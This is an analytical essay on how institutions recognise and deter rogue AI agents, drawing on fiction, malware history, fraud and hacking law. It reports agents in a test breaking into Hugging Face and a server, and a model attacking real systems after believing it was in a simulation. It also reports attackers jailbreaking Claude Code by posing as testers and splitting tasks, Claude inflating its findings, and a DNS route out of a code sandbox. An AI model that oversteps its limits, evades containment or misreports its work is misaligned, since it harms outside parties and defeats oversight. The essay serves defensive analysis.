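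The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, ran as hundreds of separate copies and, as far as anyone can tell, bore the company no ill will. Fiction is closer to the truth about the underlying problem, the loss of control that OpenAI suffered in July, than about these traits. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope of a life without work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant. In the paper's scheme, control links each hope to its fear.

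The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, explains why fiction portrays intelligent machines as it does. Films need actors, so the machines get human bodies. Stories need conflict, so the machines rebel. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier hits, so the same kinds of machines keep appearing. These reasons are unrelated to which kinds of AI are likely to cause trouble. They would make it hard, for example, to sell a film about hundreds of identical programs leaving each other messages on a package server.

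Some science fiction departs from the usual portrayal of AI as a hostile robot. Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels depict a society run by benevolent, distributed AI, and Japanese stories portray robots as friends or tools more often than Western ones do. But the Royal Society found that many British news outlets use pictures of the Terminator to illustrate articles on AI safety.

### How a false template could mislead

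Someone who expects a rogue AI to look like the Terminator may overlook one that looks like ordinary software at work. This would be a level 1 failure, like that of prey that respond only to the smell of one particular predator. The Royal Society similarly worries that implausible robots could distract people from problems that make duller stories, such as fragile digital infrastructure.

The cases from 2026 offer little support for this. The moderator of DseWiki would probably have suspected spam even if no one had ever made a film about robots, and OpenAI's staff knew in June that they were looking at agents.

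The dispute over the word "rogue" is a slightly better example. Alan Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue, which makes sense if going rogue means rebelling, as it does in most films. But an institution that waits for a rebellion will miss an agent that harms outsiders while working hard at its assigned task.

The other danger is that people dismiss a warning because it sounds like a film. Dean Ball predicts in Hyperdimensional that people will call his warning "science-fiction hype", which combines two charges. "Hype" is a claim about the motives of the person giving the warning, which a sceptical reader can investigate, while "science fiction" only means that the idea is familiar from stories. Stories have featured submarines, which exist, and time machines, which don't, so that familiarity doesn't show whether a warning is right. Expecting the charge can also discourage people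 from giving warnings. Ball says he censored himself partly because the subject is "weird and off-putting".

Ball is predicting a reaction, though, and some people reacted to the break-in differently. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader wrote that the incident was "literally the plot of terminator 2" and congratulated the staff on dealing with it. Another replied that it was really *Terminator 3*. The correction is apt, because in the third film Skynet turns out to be software spread across the internet, with no central machine to destroy. Neither reader used the comparison to dismiss the report. A reader who replied to Ball's essay was angry that he called self-sovereign agents inevitable, but did not call them far-fetched.

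These comments show that someone can compare an incident to a film and still take it seriously, though it may be harder to take a warning seriously before anything has happened. But there are only a few comments, from people who read security announcements and policy newsletters, so they are weak evidence about the public and even weaker evidence about officials.

### *WarGames* and the question Reagan asked

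*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes the best-known case of fiction helping a government to recognise a threat. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, wrote a paper about the risks of computer networks. The Pentagon was about to build the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Few people heeded Ware's warning that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and look through secret files.

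In 1980 two screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, were writing a film about a teenager who breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command. A hacker had told them about "demon-dialing", in which a program rings every number in an area code and records which ones a modem answers. They liked the idea but doubted that the military would connect such a computer to a public telephone line. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, whose press office sent him to Ware.

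Ware had helped design the software for the real NORAD computer. He told the writers that the computer was officially closed to outsiders, but some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983. Lasker's parents were old friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the president to see it at Camp David the next evening. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking, "Could that really happen?"

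On 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes and described the plot of the film in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey came back a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think."

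Fifteen months of studies and memos followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed the directive NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It described government and private computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorised access, and created a steering group and a committee to protect them. It also gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Congress did not want a spy agency overseeing civilian computers and removed much of that role by law in 1987.

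According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), members of Congress also watched clips from the film in hearings on the need for a law against hacking. The law they passed developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still the main American law on the subject.

The film therefore seems to have fixed the second step from forecast to defence, which is getting people to believe the forecast. Ware had made the prediction 16 years earlier, but it had not reached the president. The film also worked because someone could check whether its premise was realistic. Vessey's question went to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst, who knew that the agency was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and reasoned that others could do the same to the United States. Without someone like Latham, Reagan might have got the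 same answer as NBC's viewers. The film newsletter AMMC's *WarGames* recounts that the network assured them that nobody could play nuclear war with NORAD and that they could "relax and enjoy the film."

### How much credit the film deserves

Kaplan writes that the film "directly influenced" American policy, and few people dispute that it prompted Reagan's question. It is harder to say whether the directive would have come without the film, because the government had been working on the problem for years.

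*Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) traces part of that earlier work. In the 1960s American officials learned that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls carried by microwave radio, possibly from its embassy two blocks from the White House. President Ford ordered critical government calls in the Washington area moved to cables, and in 1976 he extended protection to defence contractors. The Carter administration narrowed the plan and concentrated on secure telephones. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) follows the US government's recognition of foreign threats to computers from 1965 to 2003.

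Some people had taken Ware's warnings seriously before Reagan saw the film. In a memo to staff in November 1983, the director of the NSA noted that the Pentagon's Computer Security Center had opened just over two years before. But he also wrote that "recent media focus" had increased concern about computer security, and that the concern was well founded. The film probably caused much of that media attention. *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites the scholar Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organisation had asked officials whether the plot could happen, and who called the reaction a "media panic".

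The directive's text also suggests continuity with earlier policy. It replaced a Carter-era directive and continued the work begun under it. It was mainly concerned with foreign intelligence services, listed terrorists and criminals as other possible threats, and did not mention teenage hackers like the one in the film. It told officials to start with computers connected to telecommunications lines, the weakness shown in the film, but decades of intercepted telephone calls could have led to the same priority.

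*WarGames* most likely brought a known problem to the president sooner and made it more urgent. Some directive on computer security would probably have followed anyway, perhaps years later. Weinberg is more sceptical about the influence of films in general. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched them for entertainment and that they did not change his policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. But he accepts that Reagan kept thinking about *WarGames*, and his denial does not cover computer security.

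*WarGames* also contained a warning about AI. The NORAD computer in the film is an AI that runs a simulated war and nearly starts a real one because it does not distinguish between the two. According to AMMC, Congress and the media took the hacking seriously but considered the AI too far-fetched. In 2026, 43 years after the film, one of Anthropic's models made a similar mistake when it attacked real systems during an exercise after deciding that it was in a simulation.

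The same audience thus acted on one half of the film and ignored the other. Hacking was already possible in 1983, as Ware and Latham could confirm, but nobody could point to a computer like the one in the film. If that difference explains the reaction, fiction works best at drawing attention to threats that some experts already know to be real, and is less useful as an early warning of threats that don't exist yet.

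### Writers who set out to warn

Scientists have since used films to publicise dangers on purpose. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, calls this "the WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that the advisers on the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously. Kirby thinks they succeeded, and he links the films to public hearings on near-Earth objects. In his account, the films made a warning sound less silly, which is the reverse of what Ball fears. But astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and that may have done as much to make people take asteroids seriously.

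Armed forces now commission science fiction. The US Army Cyber Institute, for example, uses graphic novels to model future threats, according to New America.

Fiction writers can also give a government bad advice. Shortly after Reagan's election, the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle brought together dozens of authors and aerospace experts to advise him on space policy. Reagan took language from their reports for his 1983 speech announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. The United States spent billions of dollars on it but got few working defences. Other science fiction authors, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, had said it could not work. The episode is better evidence about novelists as political advisers than about novels, because the group sent the president policy papers, not stories. Still, it shows that an official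 who trusts an imaginative writer needs someone like Latham to check the idea.

### What researchers have and have not measured

Researchers have studied both what stories about AI contain and what people believe. Besides Cave and Dihal's survey, an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society's workshops, found that losing or keeping control is a recurring theme in films about AI. *Scary Robots* measured how far the British public shares the hopes and fears found in such stories. An opinion survey like this can show that people share film characters' fears, but not that they got them from films. People may already be afraid of losing control, and screenwriters may draw on that fear.

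The evidence that beliefs shaped by science fiction affect official action consists of argument and anecdote. A Royal Society report warns that misleading stories can lead to bad regulation, either by influencing policymakers directly or by influencing the public they respond to. Both effects are plausible, but the report draws on experts' discussions and measures neither.

An experiment could measure whether science fiction helps or hinders recognition. Researchers would randomly assign several hundred security staff and officials to four groups. One group would watch a film about a hostile robot, another would watch a realistic drama about an agent that breaks rules to finish its task, a third would read a factual briefing with the same information as the drama, and the fourth would watch something unrelated. A few weeks later, everyone would work through a simulated incident without being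 told what to look for. Some would face a rogue agent and others an equally skilled human intruder, hidden among the usual false alarms.

If the robot film slowed people down only when the intruder was an agent, that would be good evidence that the film gives them a false template. If the drama sped them up more than the briefing did, fiction would have some value beyond the facts in it. The researchers could separately test whether mentioning fiction makes officials dismiss warnings, by asking them to fund a defence based on two memos with identical evidence, only one of which mentions a well-known film.

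An experiment of this kind would still provide little evidence about presidents, because they are few and hard to recruit. Historians could instead list expert warnings about new technologies over several decades, note which ones a popular film dramatised, and compare how soon governments acted on those and on the rest. They would have to include films that did not lead a president to question a general.

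## What malware, botnets and online fraud taught defenders

Films gave defenders second-hand experience of hostile machines, but security teams also have decades of first-hand experience. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, have disrupted the internet since 1988. Criminals have long run botnets, networks of hijacked computers they control, and have automated much of the work of fraud. If rogue agents are similar enough to these threats that the same defences work against both, security teams should not be naive toward the agents.

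Rogue agents resemble hostile software in that both can work in large groups and pose as people, and an agent could in principle spread as a worm does. But a worm's programmer decides in advance what it will do, while an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Experience with worms could therefore help defenders against agents, just as experience with dingoes seems to have helped mainland bandicoots recognise dogs. It could also be of little use, just as experience with one species of rat did not lead skinks to avoid its close relative.

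### From the Morris worm to Mirai

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that got into Unix computers by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. It often infected the same computer repeatedly, until the copies used up the machine's processing power. The usual estimate is 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, but that figure was little more than a guess.

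Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm and had the first fixes by the next morning. Distributing them was harder because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they didn't get the emails explaining what to do. Nobody had planned for an emergency in which people couldn't rely on the network to discuss it. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future incidents.

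Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Defenders often shut down a botnet by seizing the server that sends its orders, but Conficker had no fixed server. Each day, every infected computer calculated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. Defenders had to block all 250 names because the creators needed to register only one to send instructions.

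Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated domain names and began registering the names before its authors could. In February 2009, about three months after the worm appeared, they joined with Microsoft, other companies and the organisations that run internet domains to form the Conficker Working Group. The worm's authors then released a version that produced 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains, and the group got most of the affected registries to help block them. A later review for the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that the group had largely kept the authors from using their botnet but had failed to clean the infected computers.

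The Mirai malware spread from August 2016 through home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. At its peak it controlled roughly 600,000 devices, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for much of a day. Manufacturers and buyers had missed the danger because they thought of a camera as an appliance rather than a computer.

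In December 2017, three young Americans pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, but that did not end it. One of them had published the code in September 2016, and other criminals were soon running their own versions, so there was no single botnet to take down. Lawmakers eventually passed laws against the shared default passwords that Mirai exploited. California's took effect in January 2020 and Britain's in April 2024, more than seven years after the 2016 attacks.

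### Fraud and cloned voices

In a business email scam, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and asks an employee to send money. The FBI began tracking these scams in 2013 but didn't form a dedicated team until 2018 to get the payments frozen. The team has to act quickly because thieves soon move the money. In 2024 it froze about $562 million of the $848 million at stake in the cases it took up, or 66%.

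Cloned voices have made such scams more convincing. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call in which he thought he recognised his German boss's voice. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else was fake. Neither victim realised that a familiar voice or face was no longer good evidence of identity. Calling back on a known number would probably have exposed either fraud, and it would work just as well against an AI agent posing as an executive.

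In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered cloned voices. The ruling came five years after the energy firm's loss, but only weeks after someone used a fake of President Biden's voice to phone voters in New Hampshire and tell them not to vote in a primary.

In all four cases the new institution or rule came after the harm, which supports the idea that institutions prepare for what has already happened to them. Experts who already had the powers they needed responded in weeks or months, but anything that needed a new law took years, and AI agents change much faster than that.

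### Defences that carry over

| Defence | Against malware and fraud | Against AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Picks out a computer that suddenly contacts thousands of others | Can pick out an account that works fast for days without a break, but lawful agents do that too |
| Shared indicators of compromise (addresses, file names and other traces of a known attack) | One victim's discovery protects others | Useful while agents reuse the same accounts, servers or phrases |
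| Cutting off command servers | Leaves infected computers without orders | Stops an agent if one company runs its model, but not if copies run elsewhere |
| Patching | Closes the hole that a worm uses | Closes the hole, but the agent may look for another |
| Freezing payments | Keeps a thief from collecting | Also keeps a self-sovereign agent from paying for its servers |

Anomaly detection probably needs the least change. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human", and Hugging Face's alerts detected the agents that broke in.

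Cutting off all of a program's communication is difficult. The SANS diary describes a test by the security company Check Point of the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed domain name lookups. Check Point hid data in those lookups to send commands in and get results out. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it. The people who fought the Conficker worm would have recognised the method, because Conficker also depended on domain names.

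Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, wants a way to freeze the assets of criminal agents, but banks and exchanges can freeze only money that passes through them. An agent that keeps cryptocurrency in its own wallet is most exposed to a freeze when it pays a hosting company or exchanges its coins for dollars.

### Assumptions that may fail

Early antivirus software compared files with samples of known malware. An agent can write new code for each target, or use the same administrative tools as the staff, so there may be no known sample to match. Defenders have faced this problem since around 1990, when virus writers began disguising their code, and security companies responded by also judging programs on their behaviour.

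Arresting an operator helps only if the operator controls the attack. Police identified Morris within days, but his worm was already beyond his control. OpenAI never meant to attack Hugging Face, so identifying the company was useful mainly because it could switch the agents off. That would not work against a self-sovereign agent, which has no operator.

Conficker's list of domain names gave defenders one place to concentrate their efforts. Police and security companies have also disrupted botnets without a central server, such as Gameover Zeus in 2014, by exploiting the rules that all the infected computers used to communicate. Ball, however, expects swarms that mix models from different developers and run on dozens of cloud services. A method that works on one group of agents in such a swarm may not work on the rest.

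The assumption that an attacker will tire comes from experience with human hackers, who can adapt but need sleep. Defenders are also used to worms, which don't tire but can't adapt. An agent can adapt and doesn't tire. Suppose a company blocks any address that tries ten wrong passwords. A simple worm moves on to another computer, and a person may look for an easier target, but an agent can spend the night working out what triggered the block. Defences that work well against worms and hackers may therefore not work well against agents.

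### What it costs to spread

Morris's worm ran on the computers it infected, at their owners' expense, and Mirai was small enough to fit on a camera. The most capable AI models are harder to spread because they need specialised chips and a lot of memory, which someone has to pay for. Ball calls this the only limit intrinsic to AI on agents copying themselves endlessly.

Extra copies of Mirai cost its creators almost nothing. But if running one copy of an agent cost just a dollar an hour, running 600,000 copies, one for each device in Mirai's botnet, would cost $14.4 million a day. Capable agents are therefore unlikely to spread as explosively as a worm unless they can earn or steal on a huge scale.

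An agent could steal computing power, as criminals already do when they mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts. But the theft leads to a large bill, which the account owner usually notices. The agent could also run in one place and send simple programs to thousands of hijacked cameras and routers. It would then be the command server of a botnet, though an unusually clever one, and defenders could stop the botnet by finding that server.

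The limit restricts the number of agents but not the harm each one can do. About 1,200 agents used the main message board in OpenAI's July test, far fewer than the number of computers Morris's worm reached. The limit also weakens as models of a given ability get cheaper to run.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early test of these defences. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The agents carried out most of the intrusion themselves, but they were not rogue, because they did what their operators wanted.

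Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The group got past Claude's training by telling it they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Claude was therefore the first to misclassify the attack, which it took for a routine test.

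Scanning for known malicious code would have helped the targets little, because the group wrote little malware of its own and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anomaly detection worked better. The campaign made several requests per second at its peak, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually exposed it. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate the recognition lag.

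Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. This worked much as cutting off a botnet's command servers does, because every agent depended on one company's computers. The same group could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no company could have noticed or stopped it. Anthropic concedes that it can see only how people use Claude.

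Claude also made mistakes that a worm would not. It sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but ten months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human help.

### The race to patch PHP

About 70% of websites rely on the programming language PHP. In 2024 a developer fixing a problem from a security audit noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when a request used too much of it. Nobody could show how an attacker would exploit this. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team considered several fixes but could not agree on one, and the work stalled repeatedly over months. The foundation calls the delay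 "a structural failure". The team knew about the danger but lacked the staff to act on it and a way to decide what to do.

The uncertainty ended on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with AI, reported that an attacker could use the weakness to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, which makes the coincidence less surprising. Still, if two teams could find the flaw, attackers with similar tools probably could too.

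The developers handled the flaws much as their predecessors would have handled one that a person had found. They kept them secret, prepared patches and gave the largest hosting companies a head start. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and PHP released the patches the next day, 71 days after the first reports. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that attacks had already begun by then and that attempts were in the millions by 22 October.

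The mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the head start that the big hosting companies got, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle, because when a response works, there is little damage to show that it was needed.

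The attacks also showed the limits of recognising fixed code. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a tool, caught by decoy servers, that a simple filter could have blocked because it put the text "p2shell" in its requests. But The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that on 25 October suspected Chinese hackers used a version that matched no public attack code. A filter for "p2shell" would have missed it. Investigators found Claude Code on the attackers' machines and nearly 40 scripts that AI appeared to have helped write. The attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 suitable targets and took over 25 servers, three of them in a network linked to the US government. A patch would have stopped both the tool and the later version, but firewall owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer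 to supply one.

Patching therefore still works, but it has become harder to finish. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that some operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them left over from an incomplete October patch. Four days later, news broke of another flaw that reopened the same line of attack.

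### When thieves hijack the victim's AI

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Most of their methods were old. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) describes a tampered software download and a fake recruitment process. The main novelty appears to have been that Binance's own AI tools helped the thieves reach the devices of the engineers who looked after its wallets.

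A security team that searches for foreign programs may overlook an intruder who gives instructions to a program the company installed itself. Human intruders have long used a company's own administrative tools to avoid bringing in malware, and security teams have learned to watch for unusual uses of those tools. An AI tool is harder to watch because its normal work is more varied. If it writes code, reads documents and answers questions for hundreds of employees, almost any request could be legitimate.

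The aftermath of the Binance theft tested shared indicators and frozen payments. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, published the addresses that held the stolen money and urged exchanges to block it (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). By then the thieves had spent days passing the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions. The response would be level 3, because it was of the right kind but probably too slow to block some of the money. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, but this does not mean that it recovered the stolen money.

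### When a familiar label misleads

Decades of dealing with worms, botnets and fraud have given institutions real protection against AI agents, mainly through measures that work against any kind of intruder. A company can patch a flaw or cancel a stolen password without knowing whether a worm, a person or an agent was using it. Most of what limited the damage from the PHP flaws came from this experience, as did Hugging Face's clean-up.

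The experience becomes a liability when defenders give a threat a familiar label and assume the usual fix will end it. A team that finds ordinary malware can delete it, close the hole and go back to work, because the malware won't find another way in. OpenAI did roughly this in July when it repaired its server and restarted the tests. The wiki moderator who took the agents' posts for spam kept deleting pages for six weeks. Both examples fit the worst case that Sih and colleagues describe, in which an invader is familiar enough to trigger a defence that fails against it.

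Defenders can reduce this risk by watching what happens after their first response. Ordinary spam software keeps posting in the same way or stops, but the agents on DseWiki adapted to the moderator's deletions. A human vandal could have adapted too, but could hardly have posted so many pages a day. An intruder that adapts while posting at that rate is probably an AI agent, and a moderator can notice this without special software.

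## Whether legal deterrence works on AI agents

Criminal law is meant to deter people from attacking at all by making them fear punishment, whereas patching a server or freezing a payment stops an intruder who has already decided to attack. Deterrence works only on an opponent with something to lose, so it is a clear example of a human-adversary defence.

### Becker's calculation

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described deterrence as a calculation. A would-be offender compares the gain from a crime, G, with the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment, p, times its severity, S. The threat deters the offender when p × S is greater than G. S is the amount the offender would pay to avoid the punishment, so it can include prison as well as fines.

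The figures below are invented. The person and the agent each steal customer data to sell, while the company saves money by running risky tests without proper containment.

| Offender | Gain | Chance of punishment | Severity | Expected punishment | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $50,000 | 20% | $400,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| An agent with no assets or liberty to lose | $50,000 | 20% | $0 | $0 | No |
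| A company that investigators rarely identify | $10 million | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | No |

The threat would no longer deter the person if the police caught only one such thief in ten, because the expected punishment would fall to $40,000. Better policing wouldn't deter the agent, which loses nothing even if punishment is certain. The company has plenty to lose, but investigators seldom work out that it was responsible. If they did so 20% of the time, its expected punishment would rise to $20 million and it would do better to pay for containment. Lawmakers could instead raise the penalty above $200 million, but that would do little to deter a startup worth $20 million, which can't lose more than that.

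The claim that an agent has nothing to lose is an assumption. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that any capable agent with a long-term goal may find it rational to protect its money, computing power and copies, because losing them would hinder the goal. If so, the law could threaten a self-sovereign agent with the loss of at least the contents of its wallet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no wallet and took no steps to survive a shutdown, so in July the law could have deterred only OpenAI and its staff.

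Becker's model also leaves out conscience. Many people would not steal the data even if they knew they would get away with it, and some people have proposed building something similar into AI agents.

### What counts as a guilty mind

Most crimes require a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, or *mens rea*. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for AI, says that because punishment can be severe, society generally reserves it for people who acted deliberately.

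In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay describe how the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks mental states. Suppose an employee runs an agent that breaks into a bank. The employee acted purposely if the break-in was the aim, knowingly if they were practically certain it would happen, recklessly if they saw a serious risk and ran the agent anyway, and negligently if they missed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, someone who deliberately avoids finding out what the agent is doing may still count as knowing.

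Courts can convict a company, which has no mind, by attributing its employees' acts and intentions to it. No court has decided whether to treat an AI agent's apparent intentions the same way.

### The American hacking law and the July break-in

The central offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Other clauses cover access with intent to defraud and intentionally causing damage by sending code. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that, at the time, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

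No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew that they were doing so. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not consider a charge under the present Act. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession.

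Some lawyers think the Act already covers recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company that switches off an agent's safeguards and connects it to outside networks may fall under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage". But the clause applies only if the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". It would cover a hacker who enters a hospital's network to look around and crashes a server by accident. A company that carelessly lets an agent escape has not intentionally accessed anything, unless a court attributes the agent's access to the company. The next clause does not require recklessness about the damage, but it also requires intentional access.

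Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris*, the case over the 1988 worm. Robert Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally" in the law of the time applied to the access, not the damage. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The Morris case establishes that a person can be guilty of what a program does after they lose control of it. The case leaves the requirement of intentional access in place, because Morris wrote his worm to enter computers he had no right to use. Someone who releases an agent with orders to steal would be in much the same position. By contrast, OpenAI's staff told their agents to attack test targets, and the agents chose Hugging Face themselves.

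Cases between those two are less clear. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, considers a user who gives a broad instruction to an agent with known hacking skills. A court might ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that running the agent amounted to knowingly taking part. The firm thinks a conviction is much harder to obtain if nobody anticipated the agent's conduct, but says that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change that. OpenAI had disabled safeguards, and it had restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance.

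Kajunju's argument will get stronger with each incident, but it may still fail because recklessness is not enough for unauthorised access. A developer who keeps running its agents despite knowing that they sometimes break into other companies' computers is aware of a risk, which looks more like recklessness than knowledge.

Other areas of law do punish people for recklessly letting something dangerous loose. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security discusses, two large dogs killed a neighbour. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder although she had not meant anyone to die. After appeals, the state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering someone's life was enough for the implied malice required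 for the charge. If a rogue agent killed someone, prosecutors might therefore have an easier case against its developer than if it had only stolen data.

Britain has a similar gap. Section 1 of its Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, therefore raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious harm should be an offence. Section 3 does cover recklessness, but as in the American clause, only about damage to a computer. The offender must still know that their act is unauthorised.

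### More enforcement of the same law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in. It directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order specifically covers using agents to take data that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose.

In Becker's terms, the order may raise the probability of punishment for people who use agents to break into computer systems, such as the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. It cannot make careless containment of agents a crime, because an executive order does not change what the Act prohibits.

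Officials have not suggested that they will interpret the Act more broadly. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau needed to go after people who create rogue models intending to commit crimes. By 24 September, the FBI had announced no investigation into the break-ins. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charges had been filed by 13 October.

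### The lawsuits

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers a loss "by reason of a violation" sue for damages. A plaintiff needs less proof than a prosecutor does, but must still show a violation, including that the access was intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite a case in which a court let a civil claim proceed against Porsche over damage that a remote software update had unintentionally caused. The case helps Hugging Face less than it might seem to, because Porsche deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars.

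*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to the problem. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, logged in to Amazon with customers' passwords and shopped for them. Amazon said this continued after it told Perplexity to stop. Alston & Bird point out that the judge who granted a preliminary injunction focused on the access after Amazon's refusal, not on whether a person had directed each visit. By late July 2026 the injunction was on hold pending an appeal. If the reasoning survives the appeal, a company that receives a clear warning about its agent will find it hard to blame the agent for later visits. Hugging Face could not have given OpenAI such a warning because it did not know whose agents they were.

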